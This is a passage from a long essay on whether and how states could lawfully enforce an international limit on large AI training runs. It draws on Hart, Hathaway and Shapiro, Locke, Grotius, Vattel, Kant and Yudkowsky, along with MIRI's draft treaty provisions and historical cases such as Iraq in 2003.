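But Hart thought that international law was only a set of rules, not a legal system. To him, a legal system has primary rules, which tell people what to do, and secondary rules, which say how to identify the primary rules, change them and settle disputes about them. Hart saw few secondary rules between states. Payandeh worries that politicians will find it easier to break rules that philosophers describe as second-rate, and argues that Hart compared international law mostly with private and criminal law when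 constitutional law is closer. No police force above a national government makes it obey the constitution either. Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, thought Hart was perceptive about the lack of sanctions, but in *International Law* he called Hart's use of secondary rules obtuse.

An AI agreement could include its own secondary rules, giving a technical committee the power to lower the cap and a panel the power to decide whether a training run had exceeded it. Neither body could arrest anyone, but members would know what the rule was and who had the authority to interpret it.

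### Hathaway and Shapiro: enforcement by exclusion

Hart's reply doesn't persuade people who feel that a rule nobody enforces can't be law. Hathaway and Shapiro therefore accept for the sake of argument that law needs enforcement. They deny that this enforcement has to work as it does in a modern state, where the system's own officials carry it out and can ultimately use physical force.

They describe law enforcement as a chain of rules, each backing up the one before. A driver must pay for parking. If he doesn't, he must pay a fine, and if he ignores the fine, officials may seize his car. A chain for an AI agreement might run as follows:

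- No member may carry out a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP.
- A member that does so must close the site and admit inspectors.
- If it refuses, the other members must stop sending it chips.
- A member that keeps sending them loses its own supply.

Nobody in this chain uses force, and the agreement needs no officials to impose penalties because its members do so themselves. Hathaway and Shapiro use "outcasting" to mean enforcing a rule by denying violators the benefits of cooperation. One of their historical examples is excommunication by the medieval Church. *Outcasting* (2011) is their summary for the law blog Opinio Juris, in which they stress that the term means much more than shaming or shunning.

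The World Trade Organization (WTO) is a modern example of a system of rules without a central enforcer. If a state breaks the trade rules, another member can take the dispute to a panel. If the state loses and still doesn't comply, the WTO can authorise the injured member to raise tariffs against it. The WTO has no police and collects no fines, but it decides who may retaliate. This partly answers the objection that states that enforce the rules themselves are judges in their own case.

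However, the body that decides disputes has to keep working. In December 2019 the WTO's appeals body lost its quorum because the United States had blocked new appointments. A state that lost before a panel could then stall the case by appealing to a body that was unable to hear it. A panel on AI training would face the same risk if the largest member states could block appointments to it.

Some people would like international law to meet the stricter standard and be backed by force. The founders of the UN expected members to place troops at the Security Council's disposal, but because of the Cold War they never did. Hathaway and Shapiro point out that such enforcement would invite a different complaint, that it subjects nations to an outside power in the way that nations subject their citizens. A government that objects to "globalist regulation", as Trump did at APEC, would be unlikely to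 find a limit more acceptable if international troops enforced it.

Outcasting isn't always coercion. On Wertheimer's account, members that refused to sell chips to the state in the outsider case would not be coercing it, because they never owed it any. They could still be enforcing their rule, since Hathaway and Shapiro count denying benefits as enforcement whether or not it meets a philosophical definition of coercion.

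Hathaway and Shapiro acknowledge that outcasting depends on the benefits of cooperation and favours the powerful over the weak. The members could put real pressure on the state in the exit case, which bought its chips from them, but less on a state with its own chip factory. The training run in the three cases takes a hundred days on chips the state already has, so it could finish before a ban on new sales did any harm. Exclusion would work better against a state that needs to replace its chips and add more over several years.

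*The Sovereigntist Premise of Hathaway and Shapiro's Outcasting* (Opinio Juris, 2011) questions whether the theory depends too much on sovereign states as the foundation of international law. This worry is reasonable for AI, because the developer is often a company. If the company can rent chips abroad, excluding its home state may not stop the training run, and the other members would have to exclude the company too.

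### Yudkowsky and lawful force

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thinks an AI agreement needs more than exclusion. In a 2023 *Time* article, he called for an international ban on large training runs and wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He meant this to apply to countries outside the agreement as well as members.

Yudkowsky defended this position in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), an essay he wrote after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. He argues that violence by individuals would not prevent superintelligence. If an attack stopped one company, others would buy the chips it no longer needed, and if a researcher died before making a discovery, somebody else would make a different one a few months later. He also argues that a ban has to apply everywhere, because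 a superintelligence built in Iceland would be as deadly as one built in California, and that only states acting together could impose such a ban.

Yudkowsky accepts that this means force, but he distinguishes lawful force from ordinary violence. In a well-run country, people know that they can pay their taxes and not get shot. The threat of force comes from a few known sources with rules that people can learn, so it is "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". He would apply the same idea to states. If North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, other governments should tell it plainly that they will destroy the site with conventional weapons unless it shuts the site down. He treats a strike as a last resort if diplomacy fails, and rejects using nuclear weapons.

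Predictability doesn't make a threat lawful, though it is a virtue in a legal system. A protection racket can also have clear rules and punish only those who refuse to pay. Kelsen would ask whether a rule authorised the force, and Hart would ask whether the people involved accepted the rule as a standard. In the exit case, the agreement lets members leave on six months' notice. If the coalition announced that it would strike a state that followed this procedure, the strike could be predictable, but the agreement wouldn't authorise it.

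States that comply also can't always avoid force. In the breach case, the state may have stayed just under the limit but still face force if analysts overestimate the size of its training run. It could have protected itself by admitting inspectors, so force would be easier to avoid if the agreement threatened it for refusing inspection.

Some readers doubted that states can be relied on to use force predictably. One who lives in Russia commented beneath the essay that governments there write laws that everyone breaks, so that they can punish anyone they choose. Another pointed out that Parliament claimed to be upholding English law when it fought Charles I, who was the head of state. If Parliament was right, force doesn't become lawful just because a state uses it. A coalition of states would need to show that it was following a rule and would apply that rule to its own members.

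Critics also reply that most treaties, such as the one under which states deliver each other's mail, have no military threat behind them. They are right about what counts as law, for reasons that Hart explains, as do Hathaway and Shapiro. But Yudkowsky is mainly making a claim about effectiveness. He says that some treaties go unenforced and that this one can't be allowed to, because a single violation could kill everyone. Whether he is right depends on how dangerous the system would be and whether milder measures would stop it in time. The nuclear agreements he cites as a precedent only partly support him, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty relies on inspections and doesn't authorise air strikes, though it also failed to keep North Korea from getting the bomb.

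A different objection is that bombing a country that never signed the agreement would be illegal. This concerns the legality of the strike, not whether the agreement is law. The UN Charter's ban on force protects states whether or not they have joined an AI agreement, and sixty states can't remove another state's protection by signing a treaty among themselves. Yudkowsky calls force "lawful" when states apply it under a known, general rule. A lawyer would ask whether existing law permits that force, and could say no while agreeing with him about the danger.

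### The Budapest Memorandum

Some critics think it matters little whether such rules count as law, because powerful states ignore international law when it suits them. They often cite the Budapest Memorandum. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. In the memorandum, signed in December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. By mid-1996 Ukraine had sent the last of the warheads to Russia. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

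Whether the Budapest Memorandum was legally binding is disputed. In 2013 the US embassy in Minsk said that a parallel memorandum with Belarus was not. But Russia's invasion of Ukraine also violated the UN Charter, which certainly is binding. Domestic laws are still laws when people break them, and the same is true of the Charter. The better conclusion is that the law failed to stop a powerful state that was determined to break it.

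The United States and Britain are in a different position from Russia. The memorandum gave Ukraine "assurances" and did not oblige anyone to fight for it. The two countries had promised to seek action from the Security Council if Ukraine faced aggression involving nuclear weapons, and to consult if questions arose about the commitments. Critics who say that nobody enforced the memorandum by force are therefore describing a gap in the deal as well as a failure to honour it. Western states did respond to the 2022 invasion with large-scale outcasting. They froze about 300 billion dollars of Russia's central bank reserves and cut off much of its trade, and the Council of Europe expelled it, but the war continued.

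For the design of an AI agreement, the fact that Ukraine had to perform first may matter more than the memorandum's legal status. Ukraine gave up its warheads for good within two years, while the other side's promises had to hold indefinitely. Hobbes warned about this position, and an AI agreement can partly avoid it by having both sides perform in small steps. The two states with 100,000 chips each could give up half of them, 5,000 at a time, with inspectors counting each delivery before the next one. If one state cheated at the last step, it would have 55,000 chips to the other's 50,000, whereas cheating on a single 50,000-chip handover would leave it with twice as many as the other.

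## Who has the right to enforce: Grotius, Locke and Kant

Suppose one state in the exchange just described keeps its last 5,000 chips after the other has handed over its full share. The cheated state has a clear complaint. A third state that wants to force the first to hand them over is in the same position as Carla, who wanted to collect Anna's debt to Ben. It still has to show that it has standing to enforce.

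European jurists and philosophers argued about who has the right to enforce rules in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, mostly with war in mind. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius and the English philosopher John Locke thought that anyone may punish a serious wrong where there is no government. The German philosopher Immanuel Kant thought that being right does not give anyone authority over an equal.

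### Locke: everyone may punish

Locke (1689), in *Second Treatise of Government*, imagined people without a government. They still live under a law of nature, which anyone can work out by reason and which forbids harming another person's life, health, liberty or possessions. His argument that everyone may enforce this law goes roughly like this:

1. The law of nature would be pointless if nobody had a right to enforce it.
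2. So even where there is no government, someone must have that right.
3. By nature, nobody has authority over anyone else.
4. So if one person has the right, everyone has it.

Locke believed that God made the law of nature, and a reader who agrees may well accept that this law can't be pointless. Others can reply that it would be unfortunate if the law had no enforcers, but that this doesn't give anyone a right to enforce it.

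Locke admitted that his conclusion would seem "a very strange doctrine" and offered a second argument. France punishes a foreigner who commits murder there, although he had no part in making French law and owes the French legislature nothing. Locke concluded that the magistrates must be using a power that every person has over any wrongdoer. But later in the same book he wrote that even a traveller on the highway tacitly accepts the local government, which would explain the punishment without any natural right. A state that trains an AI system at home hasn't entered another state's territory and so hasn't accepted its government in this way, which means that states wanting to punish it would still need Locke's first argument.

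A punisher may impose only a proportionate penalty that serves reparation or restraint, severe enough to make the offence "an ill bargain to the offender". Only the victim has a right to reparation, although others may help collect it. If the system trained in the breach case damaged a neighbour's power grid, only the neighbour could claim compensation, but any state could act to prevent another such training run.

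Locke cited kings and governments as a real example of people living in a state of nature with each other. A treaty ends that state only if it merges the parties into a single political community, but their promises bind them even without a merger, just as a bargain between a Swiss man and an Indian in the American woods binds both. In Locke's view, an agreement between sixty states to limit AI would therefore bind its members, whereas Hobbes thought a reasonable suspicion could void such a promise. Each member would also keep the natural right to punish that Locke describes.

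### Grotius: punishing wrongs done to others

Grotius had defended a similar right more than sixty years earlier. In *On Punishments*, a chapter of *On the Law of War and Peace* (1625), he argued that wrongdoers deserve punishment but that nature doesn't determine who should punish them. Anyone with sound judgment may do it, unless he is guilty of something similar. Because people tend to misjudge their own disputes, they later gave this power to judges, but they keep it in places without courts, such as the open sea. One of his examples is Julius Caesar, who as a private citizen paid a ransom to pirates and asked the Roman governor for justice without success. Caesar then raised a fleet, defeated the pirates and had them crucified.

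In section 40, Grotius argued that because sovereigns have no court above them, they may punish grave violations of the law of nature even when the victims belong to another state. He thought people were poor judges of wrongs done to themselves, and he praised the heroes of antiquity for avenging wrongs done to others. By this reasoning, a distant state barely threatened by a training run might be a better enforcer than the developer's main rival, which would gain from stopping the run whether or not it was dangerous.

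The Spanish theologians Francisco de Vitoria and Luis de Molina had argued instead that a ruler may punish only people who have injured him or his subjects, or who fall under his jurisdiction. Grotius replied that all nations accept a state's right to punish its enemy in a just war, and that no state could have this right if punishment required jurisdiction. This reply won't persuade anyone who doubts that war is a form of punishment.

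The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel sided with the theologians in *The Law of Nations* (1758). He insisted in Book III that only the offended party may punish an independent nation, and complained in Book II that Grotius had given ambitious rulers endless pretexts.

Grotius first developed his theory of the right to punish while writing for a client, the Dutch East India Company. He began a defence of the company around 1604, after a Dutch captain had seized a Portuguese ship full of silk and porcelain near Singapore. Grotius argued that even a private company could punish the Portuguese for their wrongs in the East Indies. The company kept the cargo, so it had an interest in this argument, but that doesn't show the argument is wrong.

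### Fear of a growing power

Most people who want to stop a dangerous training run are trying to prevent harm, not to punish anyone. Grotius was stricter about prevention than about punishment. In the chapter *Defense of Person and Property*, he based self-defence on the victim's need to survive, not on the attacker's guilt. I may defend myself against a sleepwalker, or a soldier who mistakes me for someone else. This reasoning suits AI quite well, because a government could endanger everyone without wishing anyone harm.

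But Grotius also required the danger to be immediate. A private person who discovers a plot to poison him may not kill the plotter, because he can go to the authorities. States can't do that, and Grotius allowed sovereigns to act against remote attacks as well as immediate ones. Even so, he thought suspicion justified only armed precautions, not war. He flatly rejected a neighbour's growing power as a reason to attack it. He wrote that nobody can have complete security, and that the remedy for uncertain fears is defensive precaution and trust in providence.

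Vattel agreed that growing power alone gives no right to attack, but he took the fear of a powerful neighbour more seriously. If the neighbour has also shown a will to oppress others, for example through past injustice or obvious ambition, other states may demand securities, meaning guarantees of its good behaviour. They may use force if it hesitates to give them. Vattel compared this to meeting a stranger in a forest who levels a musket at you. You may defend yourself before you are certain that he means to fire.

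How much certainty states need depends on what they stand to lose. Vattel wrote that the right to prevent a danger is in a "compound ratio" of its probability and its size, which amounts to multiplying them:

strength of the right ∝ probability of the harm × size of the harm

A border raid that has a 50 per cent chance of happening and would kill a thousand people causes 500 expected deaths. If a training run has a one in ten thousand chance of killing all eight billion people alive, it causes 800,000 expected deaths. By this measure, other states have a far stronger right to act against the training run, although it will almost certainly do no harm.

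The rule sets no minimum probability. At one chance in ten million, the training run still carries 800 expected deaths and outweighs the raid. Nobody can measure probabilities that small, so a state that wanted a pretext could always name a figure high enough to justify an attack. Vattel's requirement of a hostile will would block many of these claims, but it fits AI badly because the danger may come from a system that its makers can't control, however peaceful they are. Recklessness might be a better requirement, since a developer that has hidden accidents or refuses safety tests gives other states reason to worry, whatever its intentions.

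Vattel's main example should also make an enforcer cautious. He thought Europe's rulers would have been right to fight if the king of Spain had left his throne to Louis XIV of France. The king instead left it to Louis's grandson, and other powers still went to war over it. The grandson kept the throne, and Vattel conceded that the powers' policy had turned out to be "too suspicious".

### Kant: one party's judgment can't bind another

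Locke and Grotius both worried that people judge their own disputes badly. Kant thought the problem would remain even if everyone judged well. In his political philosophy, freedom means not being forced to follow another person's choices, as long as everyone else can have the same independence. His main work on the subject is the *Doctrine of Right* (also translated as *The Science of Right*), the first part of *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). In section 44 he argued that however good and law-abiding people are, without public law they aren't safe from each other, because each may do what seems right to him without deferring to anyone else's opinion.

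Anna's debt to Ben shows what he had in mind. Suppose Anna says she has already repaid six hundred of the thousand pounds, and Ben says she hasn't. If Ben takes the full thousand by force, Anna has to live by his opinion, and if she fights him off, he has to live by hers. Either way, whoever is stronger settles the matter, even if that person is right about the sum. A court is different because it applies one procedure to both of them and would do the same if their positions were reversed.

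Ripstein (2009), in *Force and Freedom*, a study of Kant's political philosophy, identifies three defects in a world of purely private arrangements, and all three would affect a limit on AI development. The first is unilateral action. Nobody can put others under a new obligation just by announcing it, but the coalition would be trying to do this if it declared its cap binding on the state in the outsider case. The second is assurance, which is close to Hobbes's problem of performing first. The third is that general rules leave room for honest disagreement. Two governments could both want to keep to the cap and still disagree about whether two linked training runs count as one.

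Kant argues in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that a neighbour who stays outside any common law wrongs me even if he never touches me, because I have no security against him. I may therefore compel him either to join me under a common law or to move away. Applied to states, this argument would seem to allow them to force each other into a world state, or at least into a binding AI agreement.

Kant denied this. He wrote that states already have a legal order inside their borders, and so have "outgrown compulsion from others" to join a wider one. Unlike people living without law, citizens of a state have rights that can be settled, and foreigners who forced their state into a larger union would endanger those rights. He also thought a single state made up of all nations would contradict the idea of a law *between* nations, because the nations would have become one. He proposed instead a voluntary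 league to keep the peace, which would leave its members independent and gradually attract others.

Kant also ruled out punishment between states. He reasoned that only a superior can punish, and that independent states are equals. Locke also thought that independent states are equals, but he concluded from this that any of them may punish a wrongdoer.

Kant's argument that states have outgrown compulsion is weaker for AI than for the wars he was writing about. A well-ordered legal system protects citizens from each other and from their own officials, but it doesn't protect foreigners whom the state's AI project might kill. A state also can't move away from its neighbours, and if a superintelligence could act anywhere through computer networks, every state would in effect be a neighbour of the state that built it.

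### Where Kant's passages conflict

Kant wasn't consistent about how far states may force each other. In a 1793 essay he wrote that only enforceable public laws, to which every state must submit, could remove the threat of war. By 1797 he was recommending an alliance without a sovereign, which any member could leave. *The Law of Nations and the Problem of Supranational Coercion in Kant* calls this change surprising. *Perpetual Peace*, published between those dates, contains both ideas. Kant calls a world republic correct in theory there, but adds that states don't want one and will have to accept a league instead.

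Kant and Grotius disagree more sharply about prevention. In section 56 of the *Doctrine of Right*, Kant gave states a right of prevention against a neighbour that is preparing for war. He added that a powerful neighbour can wrong a weaker state merely by being so powerful, before it does anything, and that without a common law an attack on it would be "warrantable". Grotius had called a similar idea repugnant to every principle of equity. Kant's argument might let a country bomb a rival's AI data centre simply because the rival was about to become much stronger.

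Two years earlier, in the second appendix to *Perpetual Peace*, Kant had argued the other way. He proposed that a policy affecting other people's rights is unjust if it can't work once it is made public. If the smaller powers openly declared that they would attack any neighbour that became strong enough to oppress them, the growing power would have a reason to attack them first, one at a time. Announcing the policy would defeat its purpose, so Kant judged it unjust.

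Passing this test doesn't make a policy just. Kant added that a state with overwhelming power has no need to hide its plans. Yudkowsky's proposal to warn a government openly before destroying its data centre would pass if the states making the threat were strong enough, but by Kant's reasoning that would mostly be evidence of their strength.

In section 60 of the *Science of Right*, Kant discussed the "unjust enemy", a state whose public words or deeds reveal a principle that would make peace impossible if every state followed it. His example was breaking public treaties. He wrote that such a breach concerns all nations, and that they should unite to take away the offender's power to do it again. They may not divide up its territory, but they may make it adopt a constitution less inclined to war. It is hard to see how this differs in practice from the punitive war he had ruled out, or from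 the forced change of constitution that *Perpetual Peace* forbids. Kant remarked that "unjust enemy" is redundant, because states without a common law live in a condition of injustice.

Ripstein, in *Kant and the Law of War*, tries to make sense of these passages by starting from what is wrong with war. He argues that it is wrong to enter or remain in a condition where force decides everything, and that this wrong supplies the standards for when states may go to war and how they may fight. On this reading, a state may fight off an invader, who is trying to settle matters by force, but it may not start a war to collect a debt or enforce a treaty, because winning would show only that it was stronger. Section 56 is then best understood as a description of how bad life is without common law, where nobody has a court in which to complain about a first strike, and not as advice to strike.

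Shell's *Kant on Just War and 'Unjust Enemies'* (2011), published before Ripstein's book on war, offers a rival reading. She argues that Kant was less opposed to force, including pre-emptive war, than people usually think. The wording of sections 56 and 60 favours her reading, but Ripstein's fits better with Kant's argument about private judgment, which would lose most of its point if a state could attack another because of its own fears.

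Critics have also objected to what Ripstein's view implies about self-defence. If the wrong lies in letting force decide, a country should perhaps resist an invader with strikes and mass disobedience where it can, even if its army would have a better chance of driving the invader out. Most people would find that too demanding. The principle demands less in the case of AI, because members that stop selling chips to a state aren't letting force decide. Vattel thought allies could always deny a feared power favourable terms of trade without giving it just cause for complaint.

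### The breach case

For Locke, keeping one's word is a duty under the law of nature, so any state, even a non-member, may punish the state that secretly exceeds the agreed limit. But he allows punishment only of an actual offender, and the lowest estimate of the training run's size is just under the limit, so the state may not have broken the agreement.

Grotius would add that wars of punishment are suspect unless the wrong is both manifest and enormous. The state has openly turned inspectors away, which alone is hardly an enormous wrong. A training run at ten times the limit might be one, but if it is secret, it isn't manifest. Grotius allowed states to punish some wrongs still being planned, if the plan itself threatens the greatest danger. How far this supports enforcement depends on how dangerous the system would be.

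Vattel's procedure suits the case better. When a neighbour makes suspicious preparations, he wrote, other states should first ask for an explanation, and may then demand securities if they have good reason to doubt it. A refusal is evidence of bad intentions and can justify force. Here the images and the engineer's documents are reasons for doubt, inspection is the obvious security, and the state has refused it. This argument works without proof that the run exceeded the cap, although it would be much weaker if the government offered another credible check, such as inspectors from a neutral country.

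The state looks like an unjust enemy in Kant's sense, because it has broken a public treaty. No state could rely on any treaty if every state broke its word whenever it thought it could do so undetected. But the state publicly maintains that it has complied, and no court can rule otherwise. If Ripstein is right, section 60 can't simply authorise the other members to act on their own verdict. It fits better with a decision they reach together under rules the accused state accepted when it joined, though they would still be both accusers and judges.

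### The outsider case

The state in the outsider case admits everything, so the facts are not in dispute, and it has broken no promise. A follower of Locke would have to argue that the training run itself violates the law of nature, as storing gunpowder in a terraced house might. The householder intends no harm and the gunpowder may never explode, but the neighbours don't have to wait for an explosion before they act. Locke did let people restrain or even destroy whatever is dangerous to mankind. But the comparison is only as strong as the evidence that the training run is dangerous, and experts don't agree about that as they do about gunpowder.

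Grotius raises a further problem for the members, because he held that equally guilty parties may not punish each other. The state complains that the members set their ceiling only after training their own largest systems. If some of those systems were above the ceiling and are still running, the members are poorly placed to call a similar training run a crime. They could reply that they have since learned more about the danger, but this would be more convincing if they had switched the old systems off.

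On Vattel's test, the state is growing more powerful but has shown no will to oppress anyone, unless its developer's boasts count as evidence of such a will. The other states may band together, arm themselves and trade with each other on better terms, but they may not attack merely because they fear what the state will be able to do.

Taken at face value, section 56 of the *Doctrine of Right* would let the sixty member states attack the outsider. It would also let the outsider attack them, because together they are far more powerful than it is and no common law protects it from them. A principle that gives both sides a right to strike first does little to keep the peace. Kant's argument about private judgment helps the outsider more, since the members can't create an obligation for it by agreeing among themselves. They could still ask it to join a common arrangement, but it may refuse if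 Kant is right that states have outgrown compulsion.

### Judging one's own cause: Iraq in 2003

Everyone in this debate agrees that people judge badly when their own interests are at stake. Locke saw this as the main drawback of his theory and the main reason for having governments. He still preferred the state of nature to rule by an absolute monarch, who also judges his own case but whom nobody can resist. In the state of nature, a person who judges wrongly must at least answer to the rest of mankind.

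The American-led invasion of Iraq is a recent example of what can go wrong. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and to accept inspections. Iraq obstructed the inspectors for years. In November 2002 the Council unanimously found Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations and gave it a final chance to comply. Inspectors returned that month.

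In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented evidence to the Council that Iraq was hiding weapons. He showed satellite photographs and described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The CIA had not itself questioned Powell's main source on the laboratories, an Iraqi engineer who had fled to Germany. On 7 March the chief weapons inspector, Hans Blix, told the Council that the remaining work would take months. Two weeks later the United States, Britain and their allies invaded without a further resolution authorising force.

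The laboratories didn't exist. American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not rebuilt it, and the engineer later admitted he had made up his story. More than a hundred thousand Iraqi civilians died in the violence that followed the invasion.

The case against Iraq is uncomfortably similar to the breach case, which also rests on satellite images and a fugitive engineer, and involves a government suspected of hiding something it promised not to have. Iraq had a worse record than the imagined state, having invaded two neighbours and used chemical weapons, so it easily met Vattel's test of a hostile will. Vattel might still have objected to the timing, since the inspectors were in the country. A state that is already getting a security, even a grudging one, can't claim that force is its only option.

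Defenders of the natural right to enforce can say that the invasion misused it, since Locke demanded "calm reason" and Grotius demanded manifest wrongs. But the invading governments believed, or at least claimed, that they had met such standards, and nobody could overrule them in time. Afterwards they faced inquiries at home and criticism abroad, but no penalty from other states. Locke's reassurance that a bad judge must answer to mankind therefore looks weak when the judge is the most powerful country in the world. The political theorists Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane have proposed making such states answer to an impartial body.

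### What happens if nobody judges

Refusing to enforce also leaves a state to judge its own cause. Suppose the members decide after Iraq that no state may act on its own judgment, and they wait for a common authority that doesn't exist. The training run then goes ahead. The government behind it has decided that the risk is acceptable, and if the system could kill people everywhere, that government has decided for them too. It is as much a judge in its own cause as the coalition would be, and it may be more biased, since it expects most of the profit.

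This reply turns Kant's argument against the state he seemed to protect. If nobody may subject others to a merely private judgment, a government may not risk foreigners' lives on the basis of its own estimate of the danger. Kant's defenders can answer that running computers at home isn't the same as coercing anyone. States constantly impose risks on each other, for instance by building nuclear reactors, and nobody thinks this alone entitles their neighbours to send in troops. The members of the agreement also impose a risk on the outsider when they permit runs of up to 10²⁶ FLOP, because they have decided on its behalf that runs of that size are safe enough.

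So the reply succeeds only if the training run carries a risk of a different order from the risks states already tolerate. Even then, it shows only that the government can't claim the final say, not that the coalition can. An enforcer's mistakes can also kill people, and could kill a great many in the exit case, where the target has nuclear weapons.

The two kinds of mistake differ in how easily they can be corrected. If the coalition persuades or pressures a government to pause a harmless training run for a month while inspectors look at it, the government loses a month. If the coalition bombs the data centre, the people inside are dead whatever the inspectors would have found. Letting a dangerous run finish may also be irreversible. When the facts are uncertain, this favours demanding access early and makes it harder to justify force before the target has had a real chance to admit inspectors.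 In the breach case the state had promised to admit them, but the outsider never did, and it would still have to accept inspectors chosen by its rivals.

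## Consent: states that break an agreement, leave it or never join

The state in the breach case promised to admit inspectors, and many people would say that this promise entitles the other members to insist that it do so. Suppose Anna's loan from Ben had included a clause letting him take her car if she missed a payment. He wouldn't wrong her by taking it after a missed payment, because she agreed. Even Carla could collect the car if the contract named her as Ben's agent. Consent therefore seems to give one party the right to enforce an agreement against an equal, without a natural right to punish or a common authority.

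Applied to states, the argument from consent is that members of an agreement don't wrong a government by imposing penalties it accepted when it joined. This works only if the government agreed to the penalties as well as the limit, an earlier government's signature binds the present one, and the state signed freely enough for its consent to count.

### Agreeing to a rule and agreeing to its enforcement

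Making a promise doesn't mean consenting to any particular penalty for breaking it. If Anna breaks a contract to pay Ben, he can sue her for the money, but he can't take her car unless the contract allows it. States whose agreement names no penalties must rely on general international law, which lets them suspend the agreement after a serious breach and take some other measures short of force. A government that joins a cap on training runs knows these rules and can hardly object when other members use them, but it hasn't agreed to let them bomb its data centres.

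Whether a state has consented to a penalty also depends on who decides that a breach has happened. The state in the breach case accepted a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, but the lowest estimate of its training run is just under that, so it may not have exceeded it. At most, the state accepted penalties for exceeding the limit, not for appearing to exceed it. If it had agreed to treat a panel's findings as final, it would also have accepted the risk of an honest mistake, just as footballers accept a referee's wrong decisions because the game would be impossible otherwise. The invented agreement has no such panel, so the state did not accept that risk.

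### What the MIRI draft would have states accept

How much a state consents to therefore depends on the agreement's wording. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present the most developed proposal, a draft of fifteen articles with commentary written for MIRI's Technical Governance Team. They want the United States and China to lead the agreement and nearly all other states to join. They admit that the political will for this doesn't exist yet and that their numbers are best guesses.

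The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the cap in the invented cases. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than that. States could keep using those models, but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. A run above 10²² FLOP would need advance approval. Members would also have to stop research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips.

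Within 120 days, each member would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s, which cost about half a million dollars in 2025, could perform 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to perform 10²⁴. Anyone using a smaller, undeclared cluster would therefore struggle to break the ban.

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. Under the Council, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, the head of that body could change the limits immediately for up to thirty days. A member that suspected a secret site could ask the Council for a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. Members would also have to offer asylum to whistleblowers,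 such as the engineer in the breach case.

A member accused of a violation would have five days to explain itself. If the Council found against the member, it could demand more monitoring, make the member give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include sabotaging AI projects by cyberattack, seizing chips, and destroying AI hardware by military force.

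Article XII would let any member take a Protective Action alone, without waiting for the Council, if it had "credible evidence" that a state or other actor was building superintelligence, or was about to, in violation of the agreement. The action would have to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, it would have to follow gentler steps such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The acting state would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and it couldn't use the action to take territory or change a regime. The Council would review the action, but possibly only after the target had been destroyed. The other members would promise in advance not to treat a measured action as aggression and not to retaliate.

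All this applies to a target "whether a Party or a non-Party". Under Article I, each member also "assists, or does not impede, reasonable measures by other Parties to dissuade and prevent" the development of superintelligence in states outside the agreement. MIRI's *Summary* explains that members would not have to enforce the ban on outsiders themselves. Under the draft, only members could own AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, a restriction made "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth". Article VI accordingly sets a presumption of denial for any sale of AI chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders.

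A related text, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The drafters say they are not well versed in international law. The compute limits, Protective Actions and terms of withdrawal are nearly the same, but the two drafts share out power very differently:

| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It |
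|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | United States and China at first | Five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states |
| Council decisions | Consensus | Usually a majority |
| Training runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing | Silence from the agency for 30 days counts as approval, unless it asks for more time |
| Amendments | The Council alone can make them | Any party can block them |

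### How far that consent goes

A state that signed either draft couldn't later say it had agreed only to a limit, because both drafts explicitly set out the penalties and the standard of proof. In the breach case, the satellite images and the engineer's documents would probably count as credible evidence. Doubts about the size of the run would hardly matter, because even the lowest estimate is nearly a hundred times the drafts' limit.

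It is less clear that a state can consent to rules nobody has written yet. Under the agreement by Scher and colleagues, Washington and Beijing could amend any article and bind every other member, including those that objected. A state that joined for a narrow ban might later be bound by a much wider one, so it would be accepting open-ended obligations rather than a known penalty. The draft treaty's veto on amendments avoids much of this problem, although a majority of its Council could still lower the compute limits.

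Lawyers disagree about whether a state can agree in advance to the use of force on its own territory. Governments often invite foreign troops in, but they give consent when the troops are needed and can later ask them to leave. A Protective Action would usually go ahead over the target's objections. Its defenders might compare the target to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged to be released. Others answer that the ban on force is a peremptory rule, which states cannot set aside by agreement.

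Under the African Union's founding treaty, adopted in 2000, member states also give the Union advance consent to intervene on their territory to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. In December 2015 its security council authorised a force of 5,000 for Burundi, where political killings were increasing. Burundi's government refused to accept the troops, and a month later the Union's leaders decided not to send them without its agreement, despite the advance consent in the treaty.

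A government also can't consent on behalf of everyone it exposes to danger, such as the technicians at a data centre. Article XII requires members to minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical", but that harm is just as serious when the civilians' state has signed the agreement.

### Whether one government can bind the next

A state remains bound by an agreement even if the government that joined loses an election to a party that campaigned against the agreement, because international law places treaty obligations on the state rather than its government. In 1923 the American chief justice William Howard Taft, arbitrating a dispute between Britain and Costa Rica, held that even a dictator who had seized power could bind later governments if he had actually controlled the country.

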